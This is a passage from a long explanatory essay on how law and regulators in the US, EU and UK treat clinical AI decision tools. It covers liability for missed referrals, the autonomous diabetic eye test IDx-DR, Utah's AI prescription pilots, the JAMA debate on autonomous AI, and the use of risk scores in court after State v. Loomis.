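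Under the third condition, however, exempt software may offer options but may not issue a specific directive. The FDA overlooks a single recommendation only when just one option is clinically appropriate, and for a woman with cataract who reads 6/12 and dislikes glare, both surgery and waiting may be appropriate. A program that listed both for her optometrist would be legally safer than one that printed "refer", and would leave more room for her own treatment threshold.

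The exemption excludes urgent decisions. The FDA would regulate the back-pain software if it advised on acute injuries, because a clinician in a hurry has no time to review the basis for the advice and is more prone to automation bias. For less urgent uses, the agency recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, how they built and tested it, and what is missing or unusual in the patient's record.

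The exemption depends on what the developer intends, so the software does not become a device even if a doctor spends only four seconds on each recommendation. It also does not require anyone to measure how many errors doctors catch. Giving doctors the chance to review recommendations is weak protection, since even the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial missed many of ChatGPT's errors.

Device status doesn't require a clinician to decide either. The FDA can authorize a device to act alone, as it has for diabetic eye disease. The exemption gives developers a commercial incentive to keep a clinician involved, since they can then avoid FDA review, but it doesn't require them to. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for the exemption.

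The FDA kept many of its existing policies in the 2026 guidance (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026), although Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a cut in unnecessary regulation.

### A decision reserved for a licensed person

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, reserves one kind of decision for people. It covers utilization review, in which a health insurer checks whether care is necessary before or after agreeing to pay for it. Only a licensed physician or other health professional may determine medical necessity, according to DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024). The California State Senate said the bill requires someone competent to judge the clinical issues in the case to make any decision to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical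 necessity.

If the night driver lived in California, the law would bar her insurer from letting a program refuse her operation as unnecessary. But that law applies to insurers, so it would not stop her eye clinic from using a program to decide whom to refer for surgery. The clinic could turn her down before any insurer had a request to review.

Laws focus on refusals for good reason: an insurer saves money when its software wrongly refuses care, and the patient may not know enough to object. Requiring a licensed reviewer involves someone whose professional reputation is at stake. How many wrong refusals the reviewer corrects depends on the same things as in a clinic, above all time and the freedom to disagree.

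### European rules on human review

The European Union comes closer to a general right to a human decision. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Regulators' guidance counts decisions about access to health services as significant.

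Despite this right, an organization may automate such a decision if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes it necessary or a law authorizes it. The exceptions are narrower for health data, where in practice the organization needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A clinic could therefore ask the woman to agree to an automated referral decision, but it would still have to protect her rights and interests.

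Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but a clinic can't avoid it by having someone click "approve". The regulators' guidance requires oversight by a person with the authority and competence to change the result. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about credit scores, holding that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a program's "do not refer" might count as the decision in a clinic that almost never departs from it. A clinic that tracks how often its reviewers change recommendations would have evidence to argue that the program's output does or doesn't count as the decision.

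Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Another article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

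An override button and a warning about automation bias don't guarantee that the overseer will catch errors, but a clinician can at least cite the duties if the clinic hasn't given them time or authority to intervene.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties will apply to a system on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly, although makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private clinic that buys a cataract program in 2027 could therefore use it for many years without Article 14 applying.

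The rules may change again before 2028. The amended Act lets the European Commission limit the Act's duties where product-safety law already covers them to the same standard. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reported that the Commission also proposed in December 2025 to make the medical-device rules the primary framework for these products.

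### Learner plates in the UK

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is still working out its rules for medical AI. The independent commission it set up in September 2025, chaired by the ophthalmologist Alastair Denniston, published its recommendations a year later. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the main proposal is staged authorization, which the commission compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A new model would first work under close supervision and gain fuller authorization once it had performed well with real patients. The commission also wants continuous monitoring, a public record of safety problems and stronger enforcement powers. The government has not yet responded, so none of these proposals is law.

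Staged authorization would suit a program like the Moorfields model, which did well on its own hospital's scans but badly in community practices. It would also address a gap in the present system, in which many makers of AI devices place their own products in Class I, the lowest-risk category, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The commission thinks some of these products need more scrutiny than self-registration before clinics use them.

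Respondents to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) were especially unhappy with the law on liability. In each main group, between 77% and 88% thought it had gaps or was insufficient. Among patients and the public, 75% chose the stronger answer, that existing laws are unfit for AI. The 761 respondents chose to take part, so the figures can't be generalised to the whole population. They disagreed about who should be liable, with some choosing the professional, others the healthcare provider and others the manufacturer.

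### One missed referral

Suppose the night driver also has early glaucoma and needs a referral for treatment to slow it. A community optometrist in England photographs her retina, and a program analyzes the photograph and recommends "refer" or "do not refer". There are four possibilities.

| Program | Optometrist | Result | Who may face a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not refer" (wrong) | Follows | Missed referral | Optometrist, clinic, maker |
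| "Refer" (right) | Overrides | Missed referral | Mainly the optometrist, perhaps the clinic |
| "Refer" (right) | Follows | Referred | Nobody, for the referral |
| "Do not refer" (wrong) | Overrides | Referred | Nobody, for the referral |

To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that someone who owed her a duty of care fell below the required standard and that this caused her harm. The optometrist is held to the standard of a reasonably competent optometrist, regardless of how accurate the program is.

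When the optometrist follows the program's wrong advice, the patient's claim depends on what a competent colleague would have noticed. If the photograph showed obvious damage to the optic nerve, or the pressure in her eye was high, "the program cleared her" is a poor defense. eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* likewise says that clinicians who follow a wrong recommendation may have to show that they checked it properly. If the damage was so faint that many competent optometrists would have missed it too, her claim against the optometrist is weak, and her lawyers would seek compensation from the clinic and the program's maker.

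The clinic may be at fault in its own right. It chose the program, connected it to a camera and decided how many patients the optometrist would see in a morning. If the maker had never tested the program on that camera and the clinic didn't check, the clinic's mistake may have put every patient at risk before the optometrist looked at any photographs.

The optometrist's position is worse after overriding a correct "refer". The dated recommendation is in the notes, and the woman's lawyers will ask why the optometrist ignored it. An optometrist who gets as many false alarms as the Moorfields model raised in the HERMES study has reason to discount them, but would have to explain what in this patient's examination justified doing so. The maker faces little legal risk, since its program was right.

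In the other two cases the woman gets her referral, so she has no claim over it. An optometrist who overrides a wrong "do not refer" prevents serious harm, but the maker may never hear of the error. Clinicians can report safety problems with AI devices through the UK's Yellow Card scheme, but some professionals who answered the call for evidence did not know that.

A patient may get no compensation even for a clear mistake. In England, the woman must normally show that a prompt referral would more likely than not have prevented the damage. She can be compensated for the whole loss if treatment would have saved the sight of 60 in 100 patients like her, but she normally gets nothing if it would have saved 40, even though the optometrist made the same mistake.

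The four cases together give the optometrist a reason to refer whenever in doubt. Keeping a patient at home can lead to a claim for a missed referral, whatever the program recommended, but few patients would sue over an unnecessary trip to hospital. The law therefore gives the optometrist little reason to avoid unnecessary referrals.

The standard can change. If most competent optometrists come to use such programs, an optometrist who works without one may have to justify that choice. So an accurate program could make overriding it legally riskier, even without a statute that makes its advice binding.

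### What the maker owes

A single wrong answer does not prove that a program is defective. If the maker states that its program detects 95% of glaucoma cases, it has implicitly disclosed that the program will miss 50 of every 1,000 cases, and the woman's may be one of them. Her legal claim is stronger if the miss came from a fault that the maker could have found or warned about, such as poor performance on a common make of camera.

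In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for patients to claim compensation from the makers of defective AI. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it, provided the patient shows that it is likely.

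The directive also limits the maker's defense that a clinician should have caught the error. If a defect and someone else's mistake both contributed to the harm, the maker is still fully liable to the patient, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the other party. So the patient doesn't have to divide the blame before anyone pays her.

UK patients can't use the directive, and Medical Protection complained that the MHRA's commission had made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. In the US, the clinician's presence can protect the maker as well as the patient. Makers can often argue that they met their duty to warn by warning the doctor, who was supposed to tell the patient what they needed to know.

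### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator can likewise take the blame when an automated system fails, protecting the technology and the companies behind it, even if the operator had little control over what went wrong.

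Medical Protection and the MHRA's commission use a similar term, "liability sink", for clinicians who absorb the blame for AI errors. Both hold that clinicians should not answer for risks they can't realistically manage. The argument is sound, although Medical Protection has an interest in it because it supports doctors who face claims. An optometrist can catch a program's errors only one patient at a time, and usually can't inspect its training data. The maker can fix a fault for every clinic at once. Making the optometrist pay for errors that only the maker could have prevented does little to protect the next patient.

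The reply is that patients need someone who is answerable to them. If the woman loses sight, she will want to know what happened and whether anyone could have prevented it. A named optometrist can explain the examination, admit a mistake and arrange treatment the same week. Without one, she might have to deal with the clinic, the software company and the camera's manufacturer, each with a plausible reason to blame the others. Someone who expects to explain a decision to the patient also has a reason to look carefully before making it.

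Doctors mostly want to keep this role. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes a survey in which 99% of physicians wanted final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none thought AI should manage routine clinical decisions without a physician's oversight. A profession that claims final authority can hardly refuse all responsibility for how its members use it. But the crumple-zone objection is strongest when clinicians have little practical ability to use that authority, as with an optometrist who has a full waiting room and no way to order another test.

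The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel and others raise a harder challenge in a *JAMA* article. They argue that AI alone could outperform physicians who use AI, so keeping a human in the loop may make care worse. If they are right about a particular task, a clinic that kept a human reviewer there for legal protection would be giving patients worse care. The pooled experiments on people and AI make that a real possibility for some tasks, though they don't identify which ones in eye care.

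The reply is a much better argument for requiring someone to explain a decision than for making that person pay for a mistake. The NHS already separates these responsibilities. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against hospitals in England, runs schemes that cover the cost, so a hospital surgeon does not normally pay damages personally. The surgeon may still have to justify the decision to the patient and to a professional regulator. NHS Resolution has published guidance on how its schemes work when staff use AI. Some makers of autonomous devices have also agreed to accept liability for their products' errors.

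The MHRA's commission wants contracts between makers and healthcare providers to set out who controls which risks, so that frontline staff aren't "left carrying the full weight" of them. Under such a contract, the optometrist would still see the woman and explain what had gone wrong, and the clinic would compensate her. The clinic could recover the money from the maker if the program had failed on a camera the maker had approved, but would bear the cost itself if it had given the optometrist no time to look at the photograph.

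## When a machine is allowed to decide alone

Some US clinics use a program that decides from eye photographs which diabetic patients need a specialist, and nobody looks at the photographs before its decision takes effect. The FDA has allowed this since 2018, and a few other programs now make similar decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. These programs are exceptions, and most doctors don't use AI for diagnosis even as an assistant. EMARKETER reported that in a March 2026 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), 17% of the doctors who used AI used it to help with diagnoses, while 39% used it to summarize research or standards of care.

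### A diabetic eye test without an eye doctor

The test, IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), looks for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina. Staff at a primary care office take four photographs, and the program reports during the visit whether the patient has more than mild disease. Patients who do should see an eye specialist, so the program decides who needs a specialist now, but the specialist decides on any treatment. Guidelines recommend that people with no disease or only mild disease be checked again in a year.

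*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the evidence that persuaded the FDA. The team, which included people from the system's maker, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care offices. The offices' own staff took the retinal photographs after four hours of training. A specialist reading center in Wisconsin set the reference standard, using OCT scans and three-dimensional photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the staff's photographs.

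The table shows the results for the 852 people whom the reading center could grade.

| Program's answer | More than mild disease | No disease or mild | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Photographs not good enough | 10 | 23 | 33 |
| Total | 208 | 644 | 852 |

Among the people for whom it gave a result, the program had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, adjusted because the team had enrolled extra people at high risk. The team had discussed targets of 85% and 82.5% with the FDA beforehand. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, where experts had graded the same photographs that the program read.

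Most of the 25 people the program missed had less advanced disease, so a year's delay matters less for them, provided they come back for the next test. Only one had sight-threatening disease on the reading center's photographs, and the program found all 16 people with the most advanced form. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the retina directly found only 33%, 34% or 73% of cases by the same grading standard.

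A clinic needs a rule for patients the program can't judge, such as the 33 people in the third row. Staff first retake the photographs and, if necessary, widen the pupils with drops. If the clinic then refers everyone who still has no usable photographs, it sends 183 of the 208 people with disease (88%) to a specialist. If it sends patients without usable photographs home instead, it refers 83% of the people with disease.

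Cataract is one reason photographs fail. The team could not analyze the results of 73 people, for this or other reasons. Of these, 35 had a cloudy lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with 85 of the other 819 people. Many of the people who get no result from the test may therefore need an eye examination anyway.

The program looks only for diabetic eye disease. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma. The program did not flag six of them, though an eye doctor might have noticed the sign. A patient who hears "no disease detected" could easily believe that her eyes are healthy, so the clinic has to tell her which disease the test was for.

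The FDA authorized the program for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the program. The review also says that the maker accepts liability by contract, and calls this arrangement exceptional. The arrangement makes sense because a family doctor who can't read a retinal photograph has no way to catch the program's errors.

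Other companies have since made similar programs. The FDA cleared one, EyeArt, in 2020. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) evaluated another, AEYE-DS, in three prospective studies with more than 1,200 patients.

### Chest X-rays, skin lesions and a telephone call

Software in Europe and the NHS makes a few comparable decisions. ChestLink signs off chest X-rays that it classes as normal and leaves the rest to a radiologist. If it classes a diseased lung as normal, nobody checks the X-ray. A stricter threshold for classing X-rays as normal reduces that risk but leaves radiologists more normal X-rays to read.

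DERM, which NHS services use to assess images of skin lesions, has a harder task in one respect, because a melanoma it wrongly clears may spread before the patient returns. A service that lets DERM discharge patients therefore needs a much higher sensitivity than one that checks for slow-growing cataracts, and patients need to know which changes they should return for.

Dora telephones patients after cataract surgery, asks about their symptoms and decides whether they need a review. The call relies on what patients report, which suits a check for pain, redness or worsening sight. A patient who can't follow the questions or gives unclear answers can go on a clinician's list. Infection inside the eye can destroy sight within days, so patients also need a number to ring if symptoms start after the call. An NHS patient harmed by either program's mistake would normally claim against the service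 that used it, as with other NHS care.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah agreed to a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. The system can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time, but it may not start a drug or change a dose. The list excludes controlled substances, injections and drugs that require routine laboratory tests.

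Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes the steps for renewing a prescription. The system checks the patient's identity and confirms that they are in Utah. A chatbot then asks about symptoms, side effects, other medicines and whether the patient takes the drug as prescribed. The system looks for drug interactions and other warning signs, and passes any problem to a clinician. If it finds none, it is designed to send the renewal straight to the pharmacy, for $4.

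The evidence before the launch was thin. Doctronic told regulators that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The company reviewed those cases itself, and urgent care differs from renewing prescriptions, which depends more on how a patient's health has changed over time. Before renewing a blood pressure drug, for example, a doctor needs to know whether the patient's kidney function has changed since last year.

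Utah therefore relies on staged review to produce the missing evidence. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner must authorize every renewal. Doctronic would check a 10% sample in the second phase and a random sample in the third. In August, seven months after it began, the pilot was still in the first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so the best-known example of an AI that prescribes alone was not yet doing so.

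The results for the first five months, scaled to 1,000 requests, look like this:

| | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| – first doctor wanted more information | about 65 |
| – neither the first nor a second doctor approved | about 22 |
| AI passed the request to a doctor | 280 |
| – doctor thought this overcautious | about 87 |

Fierce Healthcare reports that the program agreed with the first doctor 91% of the time and with either doctor 97% of the time. The second rate is biased in the program's favor because the second doctor looked only at cases where the first had not approved the renewal, so another opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The doctors also worked for Doctronic. They judged information that the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it had not asked about.

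A disagreement doesn't mean a patient would have come to harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the pilot, said in its status report after about three months, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The reported disagreements ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". But if the same error rate continued in the second phase, a 10% sample would include only about two of the 22 renewals that neither doctor approved.

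The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that every renewal requires a new clinical judgment about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that without one, patients can stay on outdated treatment for years. It also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that ordinary renewals often don't get the review the board said they should. A covering clinician may approve a queue of requests with little attention to recent test results, and a Utah pharmacist can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. To find out whether the AI is worse than current practice, the state could have its second doctors judge a batch of ordinary renewals as they judge the AI's.

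The office conceded part of the board's case. It accepted that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers, and proposed removing flecainide and other drugs for irregular heartbeat from the list. For rivaroxaban and two other drugs that prevent clots, it wanted the chatbot to ask about bleeding before each refill and a doctor to see the patient after about 90 days. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Utah kept the program and dropped two drugs.

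Liability was less clear than the publicity suggested. Doctronic had bought malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes the company responsible for monitoring and operating the system and preserves an injured patient's legal remedies. But Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office asked the company to delete the disclaimer and lift the cap for renewals under the pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that Michelle Mello of Stanford also called the contract unclear on the company's accountability.

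Mello also warned of "scope creep," in which a vendor can change an accepted system with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. That would move the operating point, so agreement rates measured before the change would no longer apply.

In October 2026 Utah went further and let Nolla Health's app write first prescriptions for acne, from a list of eight creams and gels. Physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are sent, the next 400 patients' afterwards, and then at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that, to move to the next phase, the app must agree with the reviewing physicians in at least 95% of cases and never prescribe the drug to a patient who should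 not get it.

The first 100 patients are too few to test the second requirement well. If ten of them should be stopped, an app that misses one such patient in four on average would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten. Utah approved two other pilots at the same time, one for renewals and one for pelvic floor exercises. None of the three agreements shields the company or its clinicians from liability. Each acne prescription carries a clinician's name even when no clinician wrote it, so that clinician could be held responsible for a decision they never saw.

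### Conditions for leaving out the clinician

The better-established autonomous programs answer a narrow question, such as whether a photograph shows more than mild retinopathy. Someone can check the answer afterwards against a better examination. If the result is uncertain, the patient can be referred to a clinician, and there is usually time to correct a mistake.

All four features depend on how the clinic works. Being able to check an answer gives little protection if nobody checks it. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that removing the clinician from autonomous eye screening also removes continuing feedback on the program's performance, so a clinic has to replace that feedback with audits. Sending doubtful cases to a person helps only if the program can identify them and the person has an appointment free.

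Prescription renewal meets the conditions unevenly. Renewing a drug at a given dose is a narrow decision, but whether the drug is still right for the patient can depend on almost anything that has happened since the last visit. The consequences also vary by drug. Nolla's acne creams mostly cause redness, dryness or peeling, which a patient can see and stop. Rivaroxaban can cause a bleed in the brain, which is far more dangerous. A state could reasonably let a program renew one drug without a doctor and require a doctor for another on the same list.

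#### Referral for cataract surgery

Whether a patient has a cataract and vision below a fixed cut-off is a narrow question, and an ophthalmologist can check the answer the same week. Under the NICE guideline, the decision to refer depends on more than that, and a photograph alone isn't enough to make it for the 74-year-old who drives at night.

Wrongly sending a patient home is also riskier than wrongly referring her. If a program refers her without review, the worst likely result is a wasted journey, since a surgeon examines her before anything else happens. If it wrongly sends her home, clinicians may never find out. A clinic could therefore let a program refer adults on its own well before it lets the program clear them, provided the hospital can handle the false alarms.

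Age-related cataract usually worsens slowly, so most patients whom a program wrongly clears could come back later and still have a successful operation. But glaucoma destroys sight permanently, and a cataract program may not look for it. Before a clinic lets a program clear a patient, someone should at least measure the patient's corrected vision, check their pupils and eye pressure, and ask about glare and everyday tasks. Patients also need a way to return without another referral. Children, and anyone with sudden sight loss or pain, should bypass the program.

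#### The decision to operate

Surgery to replace the eye's lens doesn't meet most of the conditions for letting a machine decide alone. The right decision depends on the patient's treatment threshold, and if the patient never has the operation, nobody can check later whether that was right. The surgeon can't put the natural lens back, and an artificial lens of the wrong power may mean glasses or another operation.

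Every case requires a surgeon, even if a program refers only the doubtful ones, because someone must agree to operate and discuss the risks. Automating the decision would save little of that work. Choosing the lens power for an agreed target is a better candidate for automation, though a surgeon can easily check the number before putting the lens in.

### Where there is no specialist

The best argument for autonomous systems is that many patients would otherwise get no examination. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of US patients with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. In Utah, according to the state's memorandum, 22.1% of adults have no primary care provider to renew a prescription. For these people, comparing the program with a careful doctor may be irrelevant.

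Testing people where they already are can greatly improve attendance. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes ACCESS, a randomized trial in which an autonomous test raised completion of eye screening among young people with diabetes to 100%. But patients who test positive must still go to a specialist. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people with diabetes need a specialist. If half of the 1,000 go for a specialist examination that finds every case, 100 people with disease reach a specialist. A program that tests all 1,000 and finds 87% of cases identifies 174 people, but if only half of them follow the advice, 87 reach a specialist. The program does better only if more than about 57% of the people it identifies go. In the trial of EyeFM, only about a third of patients followed referral advice even with the AI.

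A Johns Hopkins study of 3,745 adults with diabetes compared patients referred with an AI test to patients referred without one. The Brighter Side of News' *AI-assisted eye screening could improve access to care for underserved populations* reports that 64.9% of African American patients got a referral with the AI test and 44.4% without it. However, everyone in the study had been referred, so these figures are more likely to be the percentage of African Americans in each group. If so, the AI test reached a group that often misses eye care, but the study doesn't show that it made anyone more likely to get a referral. The clinics that used it may have had more African American patients.

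Patients who attended after an AI referral were also more likely to be African American than those who attended after an ordinary one. T.Y. Alvin Liu, one of the researchers, thinks an immediate result convinces people they need care. His explanation is plausible, but the study relied on past records from one health system and did not measure whether patients kept more of their sight.

The access argument is weaker when patients would otherwise have some care. The alternative to a cataract-detection program in a village may be a health worker with a letter chart and a torch, who can find some conditions the program would miss. Finding more cataracts also does little good if there is no surgeon to remove them.

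People with no regular doctor may also be the least protected from an autonomous system's mistakes. In Utah, they are less likely to have recent blood tests on file or a clinician who would notice that a drug no longer suits them. The state's AI office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment. It decided against requiring this because that would exclude some of the people who need the service most.

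### The dispute in JAMA

Some advocates want AI to take over far more than screening and renewals. In August 2026, *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They think generative AI already equals or beats doctors at five tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors who depend on it lose skill. They predict that by 2030 AI will probably be ready to do such work alone in "some, maybe many" workflows.

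More controversially, they claim that a supervising doctor would then make care worse. They cite the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people reduced the AI's accuracy when it was more accurate than they were. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that they also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that doctors working with AI did no better than AI alone. Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that doctors are likely to make more mistakes when they overrule AI recommendations.

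Much of the evidence on the five tasks comes from simulations. In one study of 159 simulated consultations, physician evaluators rated Google's AMIE system favorably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of consultations, compared with 50% for the doctors. The *JAMA* article acknowledges that relying on simulations is a weakness. It also notes that some studies found doctors equal to or better than AI, and that language models can behave unpredictably under adversarial testing.

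In a 2023 randomized trial, people with type 2 diabetes whose insulin dose was adjusted by a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care by physicians. The task resembles the other cases in which a machine is allowed to decide alone, because the program sets one number and a wrong dose soon shows up in the patient's blood sugar. The trial is good evidence for automating this kind of task, but much weaker evidence that AI should diagnose any patient who walks into a clinic.

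Treatment that follows guidelines can also ignore what the patient wants, so the article's case is strongest for tasks with an agreed right answer.

The AMA replied within days. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), its chief executive, John Whyte, said physicians must remain in the loop because health care is delivered to people. He also said he didn't think "simply performing a diagnostic test" was the practice of medicine. The association's new framework for doctors' role in the age of AI lists human connection, clinical judgment and responsible use of technology among their lasting responsibilities. The AMA also opposes letting AI replace physicians' review when insurers decide what to cover.

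Whyte's reply is a better argument for the conversation before surgery than for having a doctor review every retinal photograph. If performing a test isn't the practice of medicine, that is a reason to let a proven program perform it alone. And even if medicine is more than a set of tasks, there is evidence that a reviewer adds errors to some tasks.

Both sides have something to gain. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The AMA represents physicians, whose work is at issue. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* urges caution on different grounds, drawn from medicine's decades of experience trying to improve the quality of care.

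The *JAMA* article argues that rules on liability, regulation and payment make it hard to test AI alone in real clinics. Utah's pilots could supply some evidence from such tests, but under the 95% agreement rule for the acne app, a disagreement counts against the app even when the app is right and the reviewing physician is wrong. The rule can therefore show that a program is nearly as good as its reviewers, but not that it is better. To show that, the state would have to compare patients' outcomes, such as how often their acne clears or, for the renewal pilots, how often they end up in hospital.

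## How courts treat the same question

American judges have long used software that assesses people, while keeping the decision themselves. A risk score estimates the chance that a defendant will commit another crime or miss a court hearing. Judges may see one when deciding whether to release someone before trial and, in many states, when sentencing. Researchers have studied these scores closely, partly because a missed hearing or a new arrest is easier to count than most results of a legal decision.

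### From the case file to the judge

At a bail hearing, soon after an arrest, a judge sets the terms on which the defendant can go free before trial. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the main choice is between a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying, and cash bail. Some judges there receive a Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, explain that the PSA uses the defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risks of a missed hearing, a new crime and a new violent crime. A formula combines those ratings with local policy, such as how much risk the county will tolerate, and recommends a signature bond or cash bail. A more tolerant county could get a different recommendation for the same defendant, just as a clinic with a different cut-off for visual acuity could get a different recommendation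 for the same patient.

At sentencing, the score usually comes in the presentence report, which gives the judge background on the offender. According to *State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, these reports increasingly include risk assessments.

Most of the tools are simpler than a program that reads eye photographs. They rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning, according to *Man and Machine*, a research review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026). The tools are also much less accurate. Studies of six pretrial tools found AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than chance, while the Singapore cataract program reached about 0.97 in its home population.

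### What State v. Loomis allowed

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate three kinds of risk from 1 to 10. His scores were high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment, and imposed sentences that included six years in prison.

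Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated the scoring method as a trade secret, so he could not test the score's accuracy. The score also described a group rather than him, and it took his sex into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence but limited how judges may use such scores.

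| Use of the score | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Finding low-risk offenders to divert from prison | Allowed |
| Setting the conditions of probation or supervision | Allowed |
| Assessing whether someone can safely stay in the community under supervision | Allowed, if the score is not the deciding factor |
| Deciding whether someone goes to prison | Forbidden |
| Deciding how severe the sentence is | Forbidden |

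These uses are hard to separate. Suppose two people with similar records are heading for prison, and the judge diverts only the one with the low score. The other goes to prison because their score was higher.

The rule against letting the score decide has a similar problem. Loomis's judge later said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court took this as a sign that the score had carried little or no weight. But a score is only useful if it sometimes changes a sentence, and when it does, it has decided that case. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to settle the matter in a separate opinion by allowing judges to "consider" COMPAS but not to "rely" on it. The court's requirement that judges explain which other factors independently support the sentence is more workable, because it lets a judge use the score to choose among sentences that the rest of the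 evidence already justifies.

The court also required a written warning in every presentence report that contains a COMPAS score. The warning must state that the method is secret, that scores identify high-risk groups rather than particular individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS overrates the risk of minority offenders. It must also state that nobody has checked the tool on Wisconsin's population and that its designers did not intend it for sentencing. These warnings don't tell judges how far to discount a given score.

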